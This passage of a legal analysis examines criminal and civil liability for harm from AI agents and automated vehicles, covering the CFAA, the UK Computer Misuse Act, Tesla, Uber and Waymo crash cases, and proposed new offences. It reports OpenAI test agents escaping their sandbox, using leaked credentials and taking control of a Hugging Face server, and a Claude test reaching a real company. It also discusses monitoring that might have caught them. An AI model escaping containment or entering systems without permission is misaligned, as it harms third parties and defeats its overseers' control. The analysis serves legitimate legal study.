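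On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause the damage as well as to enter the computers. The court disagreed, because "intentionally" in the statute applied only to the access, so it didn't matter that he had wanted the program to be harmless or that he was no longer directing it when it caused the crashes.

| Defendant | Entering other people's computers | Permission | Harm |
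|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | Intended | Knew he had none for most of them | Not intended |
| OpenAI, on its own account | Not intended | Never asked for any, because it planned no entry | Not intended |
| Anthropic, on its own account | Intended only for simulated targets | Thought it had permission | Not intended |

*Morris* supports Cohen and colleagues on one point, that OpenAI could not defend itself merely by saying that nobody directed each step of the attack. But Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers when he released it, whereas OpenAI had built a sandbox to prevent that. The other case they cite, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), has the same weakness as a precedent, because Porsche meant to send the remote software update that allegedly damaged a customer's car.

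*Morris* would be a good precedent against a user who tells an agent to break into a rival's network but does not expect it to wipe the files. Because that user intended the entry, the prosecutor could charge an offence that requires only recklessness about the damage or, under § 1030(a)(5)(C), one that requires no fault about it.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write down the risks and precautions before they weaken a model's safeguards, because a documented analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. That defence can work if the analysis shows that the risk was small or worth taking, but the same document would also prove that the company was aware of the risk, which is normally the hardest part of recklessness to prove.

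### Authorisation, damage and money claims

Lack of authorisation is easy to prove in the Hugging Face case because the company had not let the agents in. The agents used credentials that users had left exposed online, but finding a password doesn't give anyone permission to use it. In the Australian incident, there may have been no unlawful access if the agents copied only pages that anyone could read. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data is not access without authorisation.

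Damage is harder to prove, because the Act defines it as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, and copying a file leaves the file intact. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI later said that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one, which would help to prove impairment. A charge of obtaining information would avoid this dispute.

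The Act also lets victims sue for compensation if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating an intrusion counts towards that sum, so Hugging Face would probably qualify. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims might recover on theories of "recklessness or foreseeability". That seems wrong, because a claimant must prove a violation of the Act, and each kind of violation requires the same fault as it does in a prosecution. The Act also expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software.

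### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the Act against anyone who uses AI "to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". This includes using agents to unlawfully obtain data that someone later uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

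Cohen and colleagues conclude that companies may now face liability "that did not exist just a few months ago". They may be right about how prosecutors will act, but the order cannot change a statute, and Alston & Bird note that it does not expand the Act. The word "illegally" also applies only if someone has already met the Act's requirements. The order therefore matters most for people who deliberately hack with AI, whom prosecutors could already charge.

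### The gap in the UK's Computer Misuse Act

English law has a similar gap. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they make a computer do something intending to get access to a program or data, and know that the access is unauthorised. They need not succeed or intend to access any particular computer. Someone who tells an agent to break into whatever it can find is therefore guilty as soon as the agent starts work.

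OpenAI's staff also made a computer do something when they started the tests, but they did not intend any unauthorised access. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) identifies this as a potential gap in the law, and asks whether it should be an offence to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly. The section 3 offence of recklessly impairing a computer doesn't fill the gap, because the defendant must still know that what they are doing to the computer is unauthorised. Both countries' laws require a higher level of fault for the entry than for the damage.

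That made sense when nearly everyone who got into someone else's computer meant to. The entry showed that the person was doing something wrong, and they had risked the damage that followed. With software agents, the wrong may be the decision to run a dangerous system without enough precautions, which neither statute was written to address.

### Why a negligence claim is easier

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence without proving that anyone at OpenAI intended or even imagined the break-in. The claim would focus on the precautions OpenAI left out, such as the safeguards that customers get, which would have made an attack much less likely. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the instructions and controls of the public version of ChatGPT. But these safeguards would have interfered with the tests,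 which were meant to show what the models could do without them.

Monitoring would not have spoiled the tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that it would have cost $100,000 and that a break-in would cost other organisations $5 million. If monitoring were certain to prevent a break-in, then under the Hand formula it would be negligent not to monitor once the chance of a break-in exceeded 2%. After the sightings in May and the outage in July, a jury could easily find that the chance was higher than that.

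OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is useful evidence of causation, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack. Hugging Face would have to show that the monitors available in July would have caught the agents too, or that someone should have stopped the tests after the earlier signs.

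Anthropic's case is simpler because a jury doesn't need to understand how Claude works to decide whether someone should have checked that a test environment was really offline. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking the internet connections before the tests and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Irregular might have to share the blame.

In both cases, the victims' main difficulty is showing that the developer owed them a duty of care. Most of their losses are probably the costs of investigating and repairing their systems, which a court may treat as purely financial. The security company that ran Claude's harmful code has a further problem because it was a stranger, and Claude's attack reached it by accident. Its case is better compared to one where someone releases a dangerous program on a public network, because harm to strangers is the obvious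 risk of doing so. The developer could instead compare the company to Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance from the exploding parcel.

### Complaints, lawsuits and the missing prosecution

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. According to Alston & Bird, no court had decided a criminal case under the Act involving hacking by an autonomous agent as of the end of July. In mid-November, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) described several civil suits against OpenAI and mentioned no criminal charges over the intrusions.

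Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit group, filed the first civil suit, against OpenAI, in a California state court on 29 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST wants an order to prevent further intrusions. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. The words about causing access make it easier to hold a company responsible for what its agents do. In *Amazon*, the Ninth Circuit thought a claim under this law would probably fail too, because the customers were still the ones accessing the site. But OpenAI had no customer in that position, and a federal court's reading of California law does not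 bind California's state courts.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also cites section 1714.46, the new California rule that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". The rule removes an excuse but doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST alleges OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. The published evidence shows that some staff knew about forbidden internet access in May, but not that they knew agents were entering another company's computers. The rule also covers harm "to the plaintiff", but the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST. Hugging Face would have a stronger claim, but its chief executive has praised OpenAI's cooperation.

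California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, making two claims that avoid most of these difficulties. The first is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. The second is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safely it tests its models. Neither claim requires proof that anyone meant to break into Hugging Face.

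The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. For a hacking charge, whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them would matter less than the lack of any intention to enter. Either could be enough for a claim based on carelessness. The nuisance claim has a separate weakness because the known victims are particular organisations, not the public at large. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's answer that the company's conduct could put critical infrastructure and the public at risk.

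OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. Appeals to industry practice are a weak defence to a claim of carelessness. The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, OpenAI's profits from the conduct, and an order to change its practices. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be at most $200,000 per defendant. It could be far larger if the court counted every user whom OpenAI had misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests its models is probably the more serious threat.

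## Automated driving: how each grade of fault has been applied

Prosecutors have brought no known charges over the 2026 intrusions by software agents, but they have won convictions over fatal crashes in automated cars, all against people who were in the driver's seat. Tesla's Autopilot and its newer Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steer and control the car's speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Robotaxis such as Waymo's have no driver to prosecute.

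### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, investigated the crash and reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the car not to brake in an emergency and relied on Vasquez to do so. She was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

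Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which Arizona's *13-1102. Negligent homicide; classification* defines as causing a death with criminal negligence. Arizona's *13-105. Definitions* closely follows the Model Penal Code in defining criminal negligence, so a jury could have convicted Vasquez even if she never thought about the danger, provided that her failure to notice it was gross.

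In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. FindLaw's *Arizona Revised Statutes Title 13. Criminal Code § 13-1201. Endangerment; classification* defines endangerment as "recklessly" exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Vasquez therefore pleaded guilty to a crime that has a higher fault requirement but is less serious because it doesn't require a death. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether she had been aware of the danger.

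What the backup driver was looking at would have mattered at a trial. Authorities said she was streaming the television show *The Voice* on a phone, according to TTNews' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone. A jury might have blamed her less, and Uber more, for reading a message from her employer. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

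Prosecutors never charged Uber. The local prosecutor's office had worked with the company before, so it sent the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another county. In a March letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. She recommended an expert analysis of what Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, "would or should have seen" that night. What Vasquez should have seen is the question for negligence. It was uncertain what Vasquez could have seen, because the car's sensors had detected Herzberg at a distance and in light that might have prevented a person from seeing her.

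A good deal of evidence suggested that Uber had been careless. The NTSB criticised its risk assessments, its supervision of safety drivers, and its lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's testing unit had no formal safety plan. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

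This evidence would support a civil claim for negligence. To convict Uber of negligent homicide, a prosecutor would have had to prove that the failures were gross and caused the death. In Arizona, a company is normally guilty of a felony only if its directors or a senior manager took part in the conduct, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it. But removing the second employee is the kind of decision senior managers make, so this rule doesn't obviously explain why Polk found no basis for a charge.

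### Kevin Aziz Riad and the red light

In December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot when his Tesla left a freeway near Los Angeles at 74 mph, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Carrier Management describes his case as probably the first American felony prosecution of a driver using a partially automated system.

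Aziz Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. Under California's standard jury instruction, a driver is grossly negligent if he acts in a "reckless way" that creates a high risk of death or great bodily injury, and a reasonable person would have known of that risk. The driver need not have known of it himself, so the offence requires what this report calls criminal negligence, not recklessness.

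Using Autopilot was a poor excuse. Tesla said the system could keep the car in its lane, keep its distance from the car in front and change lanes. None of these functions stops a car at a red light, and an ordinary driver would know to slow down after leaving a freeway.

Aziz Riad faced more than seven years in prison, but the judge gave him probation, which Alcazar Lopez's widow thought too lenient. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, said that people should answer for failing to control a two-ton vehicle, but added that there was no evidence Aziz Riad had intended to kill anyone. Lack of intent is no defence to an offence based on gross negligence, but it is a good reason for a lighter sentence.

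### Michael Butler and the accelerator

The most recent of these prosecutions requires proof of recklessness. On 19 June 2026, Michael Butler's Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed Martha Avila, aged 76. Butler, who was delivering food for DoorDash, said that the car had been driving itself and that he had "passed out".

The account in court records is different, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). Someone pressed the accelerator and took the car through a stop sign. The car was then supposed to turn left, but the driver pressed the accelerator again and the car went straight. Within six seconds the pedal was all the way down, and the car hit the house at 73 mph without anyone touching the brake. Investigators found no mechanical fault, and medical tests found no seizure, stroke, heart attack,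 alcohol or street drugs.

Under the Texas Legislature's *Penal Code*, manslaughter means recklessly causing a death. Causing one by criminal negligence is a separate, lesser offence. The prosecutor must therefore prove that Butler was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of killing someone. The general part of the Texas Legislature's *Penal Code* also requires a voluntary act, which an unconscious driver does not perform. The outcome could depend on which of these accounts the jury believes:

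| Why the accelerator was down | Butler's state of mind about a death | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| He wanted to go faster and realised that he might kill someone | Recklessness | Guilty of manslaughter, with 2 to 20 years in prison |
| He meant to press the brake, or never thought about the danger | No awareness of the risk | Guilty of criminally negligent homicide if the failure was gross; otherwise not guilty of either offence |
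| He was unconscious | None at that moment | Not guilty, unless he had already been reckless or grossly negligent in driving at all |

Investigators found searches on Butler's phone such as "Tesla FSD too timid". Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* reports that prosecutors are using the searches as evidence that he overrode the car's speed on purpose. They suggest that he had noticed how the system behaved and wanted it to drive faster. That would give him a reason to press the pedal, which makes it less likely that he was unconscious.

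They are much weaker evidence that he foresaw a death. A driver who finds the car too slow at stop signs may press the accelerator for a moment without thinking it dangerous, but that habit would not explain holding the pedal to the floor for six seconds while heading for a house. Electrek thinks Butler probably panicked and pressed the wrong pedal. The driving is the prosecution's better evidence of awareness, since anyone conscious and accelerating to 73 mph on a residential street would probably have noticed the danger.

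If the jury thinks Butler may have passed out, the prosecutor would have to rely on a decision Butler made beforehand, as in *Decina*, the case of the driver with epilepsy. A Texas case shows how little evidence can be enough to convict. Dorothy Holloway had a cardiac arrest at the wheel and killed another driver. She was not wearing the portable defibrillator that her doctors had told her to wear except in the shower. A jury convicted her of manslaughter, and the state's highest criminal court refused to hear her appeal. Judge Walker (2020) dissented from the refusal in *Dorothy A. Holloway v. The State of Texas*, arguing that the doctors had warned her about her own death and had never told her not to drive, so she might have been negligent but was not reckless about other drivers. Butler denied feeling ill that day and had no history of seizures, so the case against him would be even weaker.

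ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026) reported that the court had scheduled his arraignment, when a defendant answers the charge, for 6 July. The judge had set bond at $150,000. By early December 2026 there was no public report of a plea or a trial.

### How a jury divided the fault in *Benavides*

Avila's family is suing both Butler and Tesla for negligence. Tesla says Butler overrode the system, but this may not be a complete defence, because Tesla has already lost a similar case in Florida.

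In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator. The Marquette Law School Faculty Blog's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026) explains that this overrode Autopilot's control of speed, but not its steering, automatic emergency braking or collision warnings.

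In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had already settled with the victims, and his only other penalty was a $1,000 fine. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed.

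The claims against Tesla concerned defective design and inadequate warnings. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, the victims argued that the car should have had three more features:

- a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
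- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

The Chamber, a business group, replies that these features were not standard in 2019, and that the extra braking could have made cars stop for imaginary obstacles and cause other crashes. It also argues that Tesla had no duty to warn drivers about the obvious danger of looking for a phone while speeding. Its main worry is that Tesla could have reduced its legal risk by leaving Autopilot out, because the victims claimed only that cars with Autopilot needed these features.

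But Autopilot may have created part of the danger. A driver who thinks the car will steer and brake is more likely to reach for a phone, so a car with Autopilot may need safeguards that an ordinary car does not. Since 2017, General Motors had offered a system that had a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped highways. That is fairly good evidence that two of the three features were feasible, although it doesn't prove that either would have prevented this crash. The objection about imaginary obstacles is more persuasive, because a braking feature that causes crashes may fail the risk-utility test.

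### Why punitive damages require more fault

The $42.6 million compensates for part of the victims' losses. The jury could award it without finding that anyone at Tesla had knowingly endangered people. The $200 million goes beyond any loss and is meant to punish Tesla and deter similar conduct, so it needs some of the same justification as a criminal penalty.

Florida law requires "clear and convincing evidence" of intentional misconduct or gross negligence before a jury can award punitive damages. This standard of proof is higher than in ordinary civil cases but lower than in criminal ones. For this purpose, the state defines gross negligence as conduct so careless that it amounts to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, people's lives, safety or rights. In 1986 the Florida Supreme Court said that a manufacturer must have shown a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter".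 A company can therefore owe compensation for a defective product without owing punitive damages.

The Chamber argues that Tesla's conduct was not bad enough for punitive damages, because the car met all industry standards and came with extensive warnings. Industry custom is a weak defence to ordinary negligence, but meeting industry standards is better evidence against conscious disregard. The Chamber also cites *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court rejected a claim for punitive damages over another Autopilot crash for similar reasons. Federal judges applying Florida law should normally follow such a ruling. But the *Banner* court was deciding before trial whether the claim could go ahead, whereas the *Benavides* jury had heard all the evidence.

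Florida normally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, but the parties disagree about which amount to multiply.

| Compensatory damages used | Three times that amount | $200 million as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| The victims' total losses, $129 million | $387 million | 1.6 |
| Tesla's 33% share, $42.57 million | $127.71 million | 4.7 |

Judge Bloom measured the punitive award against the total compensation. The Chamber prefers to use Tesla's share, and cites a 2023 tobacco case in which the Florida Supreme Court judged a punitive award against the $150,000 that the company owed after a 50% reduction, not the full $300,000. It adds that if courts used the total, a company only 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages.

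The Chamber also argues that the award violates the US Constitution, because the Supreme Court has said that when compensation is already large, punitive damages may have to be no larger than the compensation. Either argument about size could reduce the award without clearing Tesla of gross negligence. The argument based on the tobacco case seems easier for Tesla to win, since the court would not have to decide how blameworthy the company was.

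### Whether the nearest human takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In this case, the technology and the company behind it are protected.

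Vasquez's lawyer made a similar complaint. He told the judge that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was "not a question of if but when". Uber had also prevented the car from braking in an emergency and asked her to watch a system that usually worked. People are bad at this kind of monitoring, and Uber could have known that. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

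Both arguments are partly right. Uber's choices made a lapse more likely, which is a good reason not to punish a brief one but a much weaker excuse for looking at a phone throughout the trip. If the system had instead driven well for hours and then given Vasquez one second to take over, she would have had the job of supervising it without a real chance to prevent the crash, and Hart's requirement of a fair opportunity to obey the law would count against punishing her.

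The complaint applies less well to the other drivers. Aziz Riad could have braked for the red light, and if the court records are right, Butler's own foot caused the crash.

The sentences don't suggest that courts treat drivers of automated cars especially harshly. In 2023, the year Vasquez was sentenced, a judge in the same Arizona county gave Amanda Schlief four and a half years in prison for negligent homicide. She had been texting in an ordinary car when she hit a motorcyclist, according to the Arizona Department of Public Safety's *Driver Convicted of Negligent Homicide*. Vasquez got probation despite two earlier felony convictions. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they are consistent with judges treating automation as a reason for leniency.

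The stronger complaint is that prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. They could have charged both, because in criminal law blaming one party does not reduce the blame on another. But a driver's fault is easier to prove. A camera recorded Vasquez looking down, whereas Uber's failures came from many decisions by different people. The civil case, *Benavides*, was the only one in which a jury held both the driver and the company, Tesla, partly responsible.

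The same problem could arise in an office. Suppose a company makes one clerk approve 500 actions by a software agent every hour, and the clerk lets a harmful one through. The company would be more to blame than the clerk, because it allowed only about seven seconds to check each action, even though the clerk's mistake would be easier to see.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle in advance when the person in the driver's seat is responsible. It applies to vehicles that the government has authorised as able to drive themselves safely and legally without anyone monitoring them. Under the Act, the "user-in-charge" is a person in a position to take the controls while such a vehicle is driving itself.

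Section 47 gives this user immunity from offences arising from how the vehicle drives. Suppose an authorised car runs a red light and injures a cyclist while its user is reading a newspaper. The user is not guilty of careless or dangerous driving, however little attention they were paying.

The most important exception in section 48 applies when the car tells the user to take over. Once the time allowed for this runs out, the user is responsible for the driving again, even if they have not taken control. The user also keeps a driver's other duties, such as being insured and sober.

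Vasquez, Aziz Riad and Butler would have had no immunity under this law, because all of them were supposed to be watching the road. This is a sensible place to draw the line, but drivers need to know which kind of car they are in. The Act therefore makes it an offence to market a driver-assistance system in a way that could lead people to think the car drives itself.

A company that puts an authorised car on the road does not take over the user's liability for careless driving. Regulators can fine the company or suspend the authorisation, and the Act's main offences for companies concern safety information. Section 24 makes it a crime to give the authorities false or misleading information relevant to a vehicle's safety, or to withhold such information. The prosecutor need not prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, but the company has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and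 exercised all due diligence. This resembles the middle category of offence in Canadian law.

Section 25 creates a more serious offence when the false or missing information concerned a danger that later killed or seriously injured someone. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison, which only individuals can serve. Sections 26 and 27 extend liability to people within the company, including managers who consented to the offence or connived in it. Connivance is close to wilful blindness, since it means knowing roughly what is happening and letting it continue.

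These offences do not cover some serious carelessness. A company that designs a car badly but reports its test results honestly does not commit them, even if the car kills someone. Prosecutors could still charge the company with corporate manslaughter under UK law, but they would have to prove a gross failure in which senior management played a substantial part.

An American case shows the kind of conduct that section 24 covers. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise's report to federal regulators left out the dragging. In 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that postponed prosecution. The American offence required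 intent to influence the investigation, whereas a prosecutor in Britain could succeed without proving intent if the company had been careless about what it reported.

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer of a car that was driving itself to compensate people injured by the car, without proof of a crime or any other fault. The insurer can then claim the money from whoever was responsible. For example, a cyclist hit by a self-driving car that ran a red light would not have to find out why the software failed to stop.

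Most of the 2024 Act takes effect only when ministers bring it into force. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the user's immunity and the company offences do not yet apply.

### California's notices and the Waymo freeway ban

In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They could not issue a ticket because the taxi had no driver. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, police can instead send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer must report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars.

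An officer issuing the notice only has to record what the car did, so no one has to decide whether an engineer was careless. The notice is not a conviction and carries no fine of its own, but if the notices reveal a pattern, the department can limit where the company's cars operate, reduce their number or suspend its permit.

California took stronger action on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several of them had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), the company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

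A criminal prosecution would have been difficult, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign that anyone at Waymo wanted or expected the cars to drive into the closure. A negligence claim would have failed because nobody was injured. The ban could still protect road workers from cars in future.

Waymo's best argument against the ban is its overall safety record. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If some passengers switch to ordinary cars on the freeway, the ban could lead to more injuries. But the overall record doesn't show that the cars can handle construction closures, and regulators can restrict one dangerous kind of driving without stopping the rest.

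This is close to what Wootton wanted for human offenders, since the state acts to prevent harm without first deciding who deserves punishment. The approach is easier to accept for a fleet of cars, because restricting the fleet doesn't imprison anyone or condemn them as a wrongdoer. But it doesn't compensate victims either. If a driverless car had killed a worker in the closure, the worker's family could have sued Waymo, but a prosecutor would still have needed to find a person or company whose failure was gross before charging anyone with the death.

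## Proposed offences for harm that no one intended

Legislators could criminalise an earlier failure, such as running a dangerous system without proper precautions, so that prosecutors would not have to prove a guilty mind behind the final harm. The Law Commission illustrates the problem with a company that lets an AI system write and send all its messages to investors. The system learns that false claims about the company's products persuade more people to invest, so it makes them, and no employee reads the messages before they go out.

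Under the Financial Services Act 2012, it is a crime to make a false statement knowingly or recklessly in order to get someone to enter certain investment agreements. The employees didn't know about any of the statements. They were reckless only if they realised the system might send false ones and unreasonably took that risk. If they never thought of it, or had good reason to think it very unlikely, no one committed this crime, even though the system's statements misled investors.

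### Why negligence may not identify a defendant

An obvious response is to require only negligence. In *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Criminal Law Forum, 2023), Giannini and Kwik argue that this may not be enough. They call a case a "negligence failure" if risk-taking, foreseeability and awareness do not identify anyone whom a court could fairly hold liable. They include awareness because they use "negligence" more broadly than the Model Penal Code does. Most continental European systems recognise only intention and negligence, so they treat some conscious risk-taking as negligence.

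People often can't foresee what a learning system will do. In an example from Matthias, a pet robot learns to gallop to save its battery and rams a child. Its owner may have known that something could go wrong, but not what, whereas a driver with faulty brakes can easily foresee a crash.

Lack of control is a separate problem, because a person supervising an automated system may have too little time to take over in an emergency. A crash might also result from a combination of mistakes at a large company, such as badly labelled data, a programmer's oversight, lax quality checks, a faulty sensor and a rushed decision by the board, with perhaps none of them looking criminal by itself.

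The difficulty of foreseeing a particular failure is a bigger obstacle to proving recklessness than to proving negligence as the Code defines it. A jury can decide that a hospital should have had a doctor check its scheduling agent's list, even if nobody could have predicted the agent's error. The problems of control and combined mistakes are harder to solve, because there may be no individual who fell far enough below reasonable care to be negligent under the Code.

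The Singaporean, French and British models that Giannini and Kwik compare are all meant to draw a clear line between liability and immunity. A 2021 French rule frees the driver from liability for traffic offences while an automated system is properly in control of the car. The manufacturer is liable for deaths and injuries during that time if it was at fault. But the driver must always be ready to take over, so the immunity offers little protection if the car gives too little warning. Giannini and Kwik therefore want lawmakers to base the warning period on tests of how people react.

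They would also require users of complex AI systems to train for a licence. The law professor Rebecca Williams told a House of Lords committee in 2017 that the law gives people a reason not to find out what their systems do, since ignorance helps them deny liability. A licensed user would find it harder to plead ignorance. Licensing is sensible for cars, but it would be a heavy burden on every small business that uses an agent to chase debts. Training also would not make an unpredictable fault foreseeable.

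For developers, Giannini and Kwik favour offences that concern the developer's own work, such as giving regulators false safety information, which the Automated Vehicles Act has since made a crime. To prove such an offence, a prosecutor doesn't have to connect an engineer's decision to a crash months later.

### Punishing the decision to run the system

Gervais and Nay suggest an offence that a person would commit by deploying an inadequately controlled AI system. It would be similar to the Model Penal Code's offence of recklessly putting another person in danger of death or serious injury, which doesn't require anyone to get hurt. Gervais and Nay would use the new offence sparingly and only in high-risk settings, because a broad one could discourage useful technology.

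Suppose a hospital manager's tests show that a scheduling agent misplaces urgent patients in 3 runs out of 100. The manager puts it into service anyway, with no doctor checking the list, and a nurse happens to notice the first mistake in time. The manager would be guilty of endangerment, although no patient was harmed. In an American state with the Code's general offence, a prosecutor might not need a new law for this. A special AI offence would add more in England, which has no general crime of endangerment. It would also add more if it covered danger to data or money.

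The prosecutor would still have to prove that the defendant was aware of the risk. Gervais and Nay think this will become easier as evidence accumulates that agents keep pursuing their goals when they meet obstacles. But such evidence shows only that agents in general can misbehave, and a company's own test results are much better proof of what its managers knew.

Gervais and Nay add that a company which declines to stress-test an opaque system may be wilfully blind. But failing to investigate is not enough under *Global-Tech*, so a company that never thought of testing would not be wilfully blind, however careless it was.

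After the attack on Hugging Face, the law firm Mishcon de Reya raised the possibility of a broader offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real-world cyber harm. Almost any general-purpose agent with internet access can cause such harm, so the fault requirement would have to separate the guilty from the innocent. "Release" may also be too narrow, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a test before any release.

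The choice between "recklessly" and "negligently" could decide a case like OpenAI's. If the managers who dealt with the July outage did not understand what the agents had been doing, they may not have been aware of the risk when the tests resumed, and so may not have been reckless. A jury could still find them negligent, on the grounds that they should have understood and that failing to do so was a gross lapse.

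### Singapore's proposals

In 2018 a committee reviewing Singapore's Penal Code drafted two offences about computer programs, including AI. It worried that being the first country to adopt such laws might drive AI companies away, but still advised the government to develop a framework. A committee of the Singapore Academy of Law, a professional body, returned to the two drafts in its 2021 report on robotics and AI. According to Giannini and Kwik, who call them Offence A and Offence B, the report considered four options:

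- giving AI systems legal personality so that courts could convict them, which the committee rejected
- Offence A, for people who make, alter or use a program in a way that endangers life or personal safety
- Offence B, for people who don't take reasonable steps to stop a program in their care from causing likely harm
- a safety duty like the one that employers owe in the workplace.

Offence A requires the person to act knowingly, rashly or negligently. In Singapore, rashness usually means acting while aware of the risk, so it is close to recklessness. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, a fine of 5,000 Singapore dollars, or both.

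Offence B carries the same penalty and is meant to cover other kinds of danger and users who don't foresee what a program will do. It applies if the program is likely to injure someone or to cause "any danger or annoyance to the public", and the person in charge "knowingly omits to take reasonable steps" to prevent this.

It is unclear what the accused must know. Suppose a shopkeeper knows that he has not updated his cleaning robot, but does not know that the old software may drive it into customers. He could be guilty if he only has to know that he left out the update, but he is innocent if he must also know that the robot is dangerous. Giannini and Kwik read the offence the first way and think it goes too far. An English or American court would probably read it the second way, because of the presumption that a crime requires a guilty mind.

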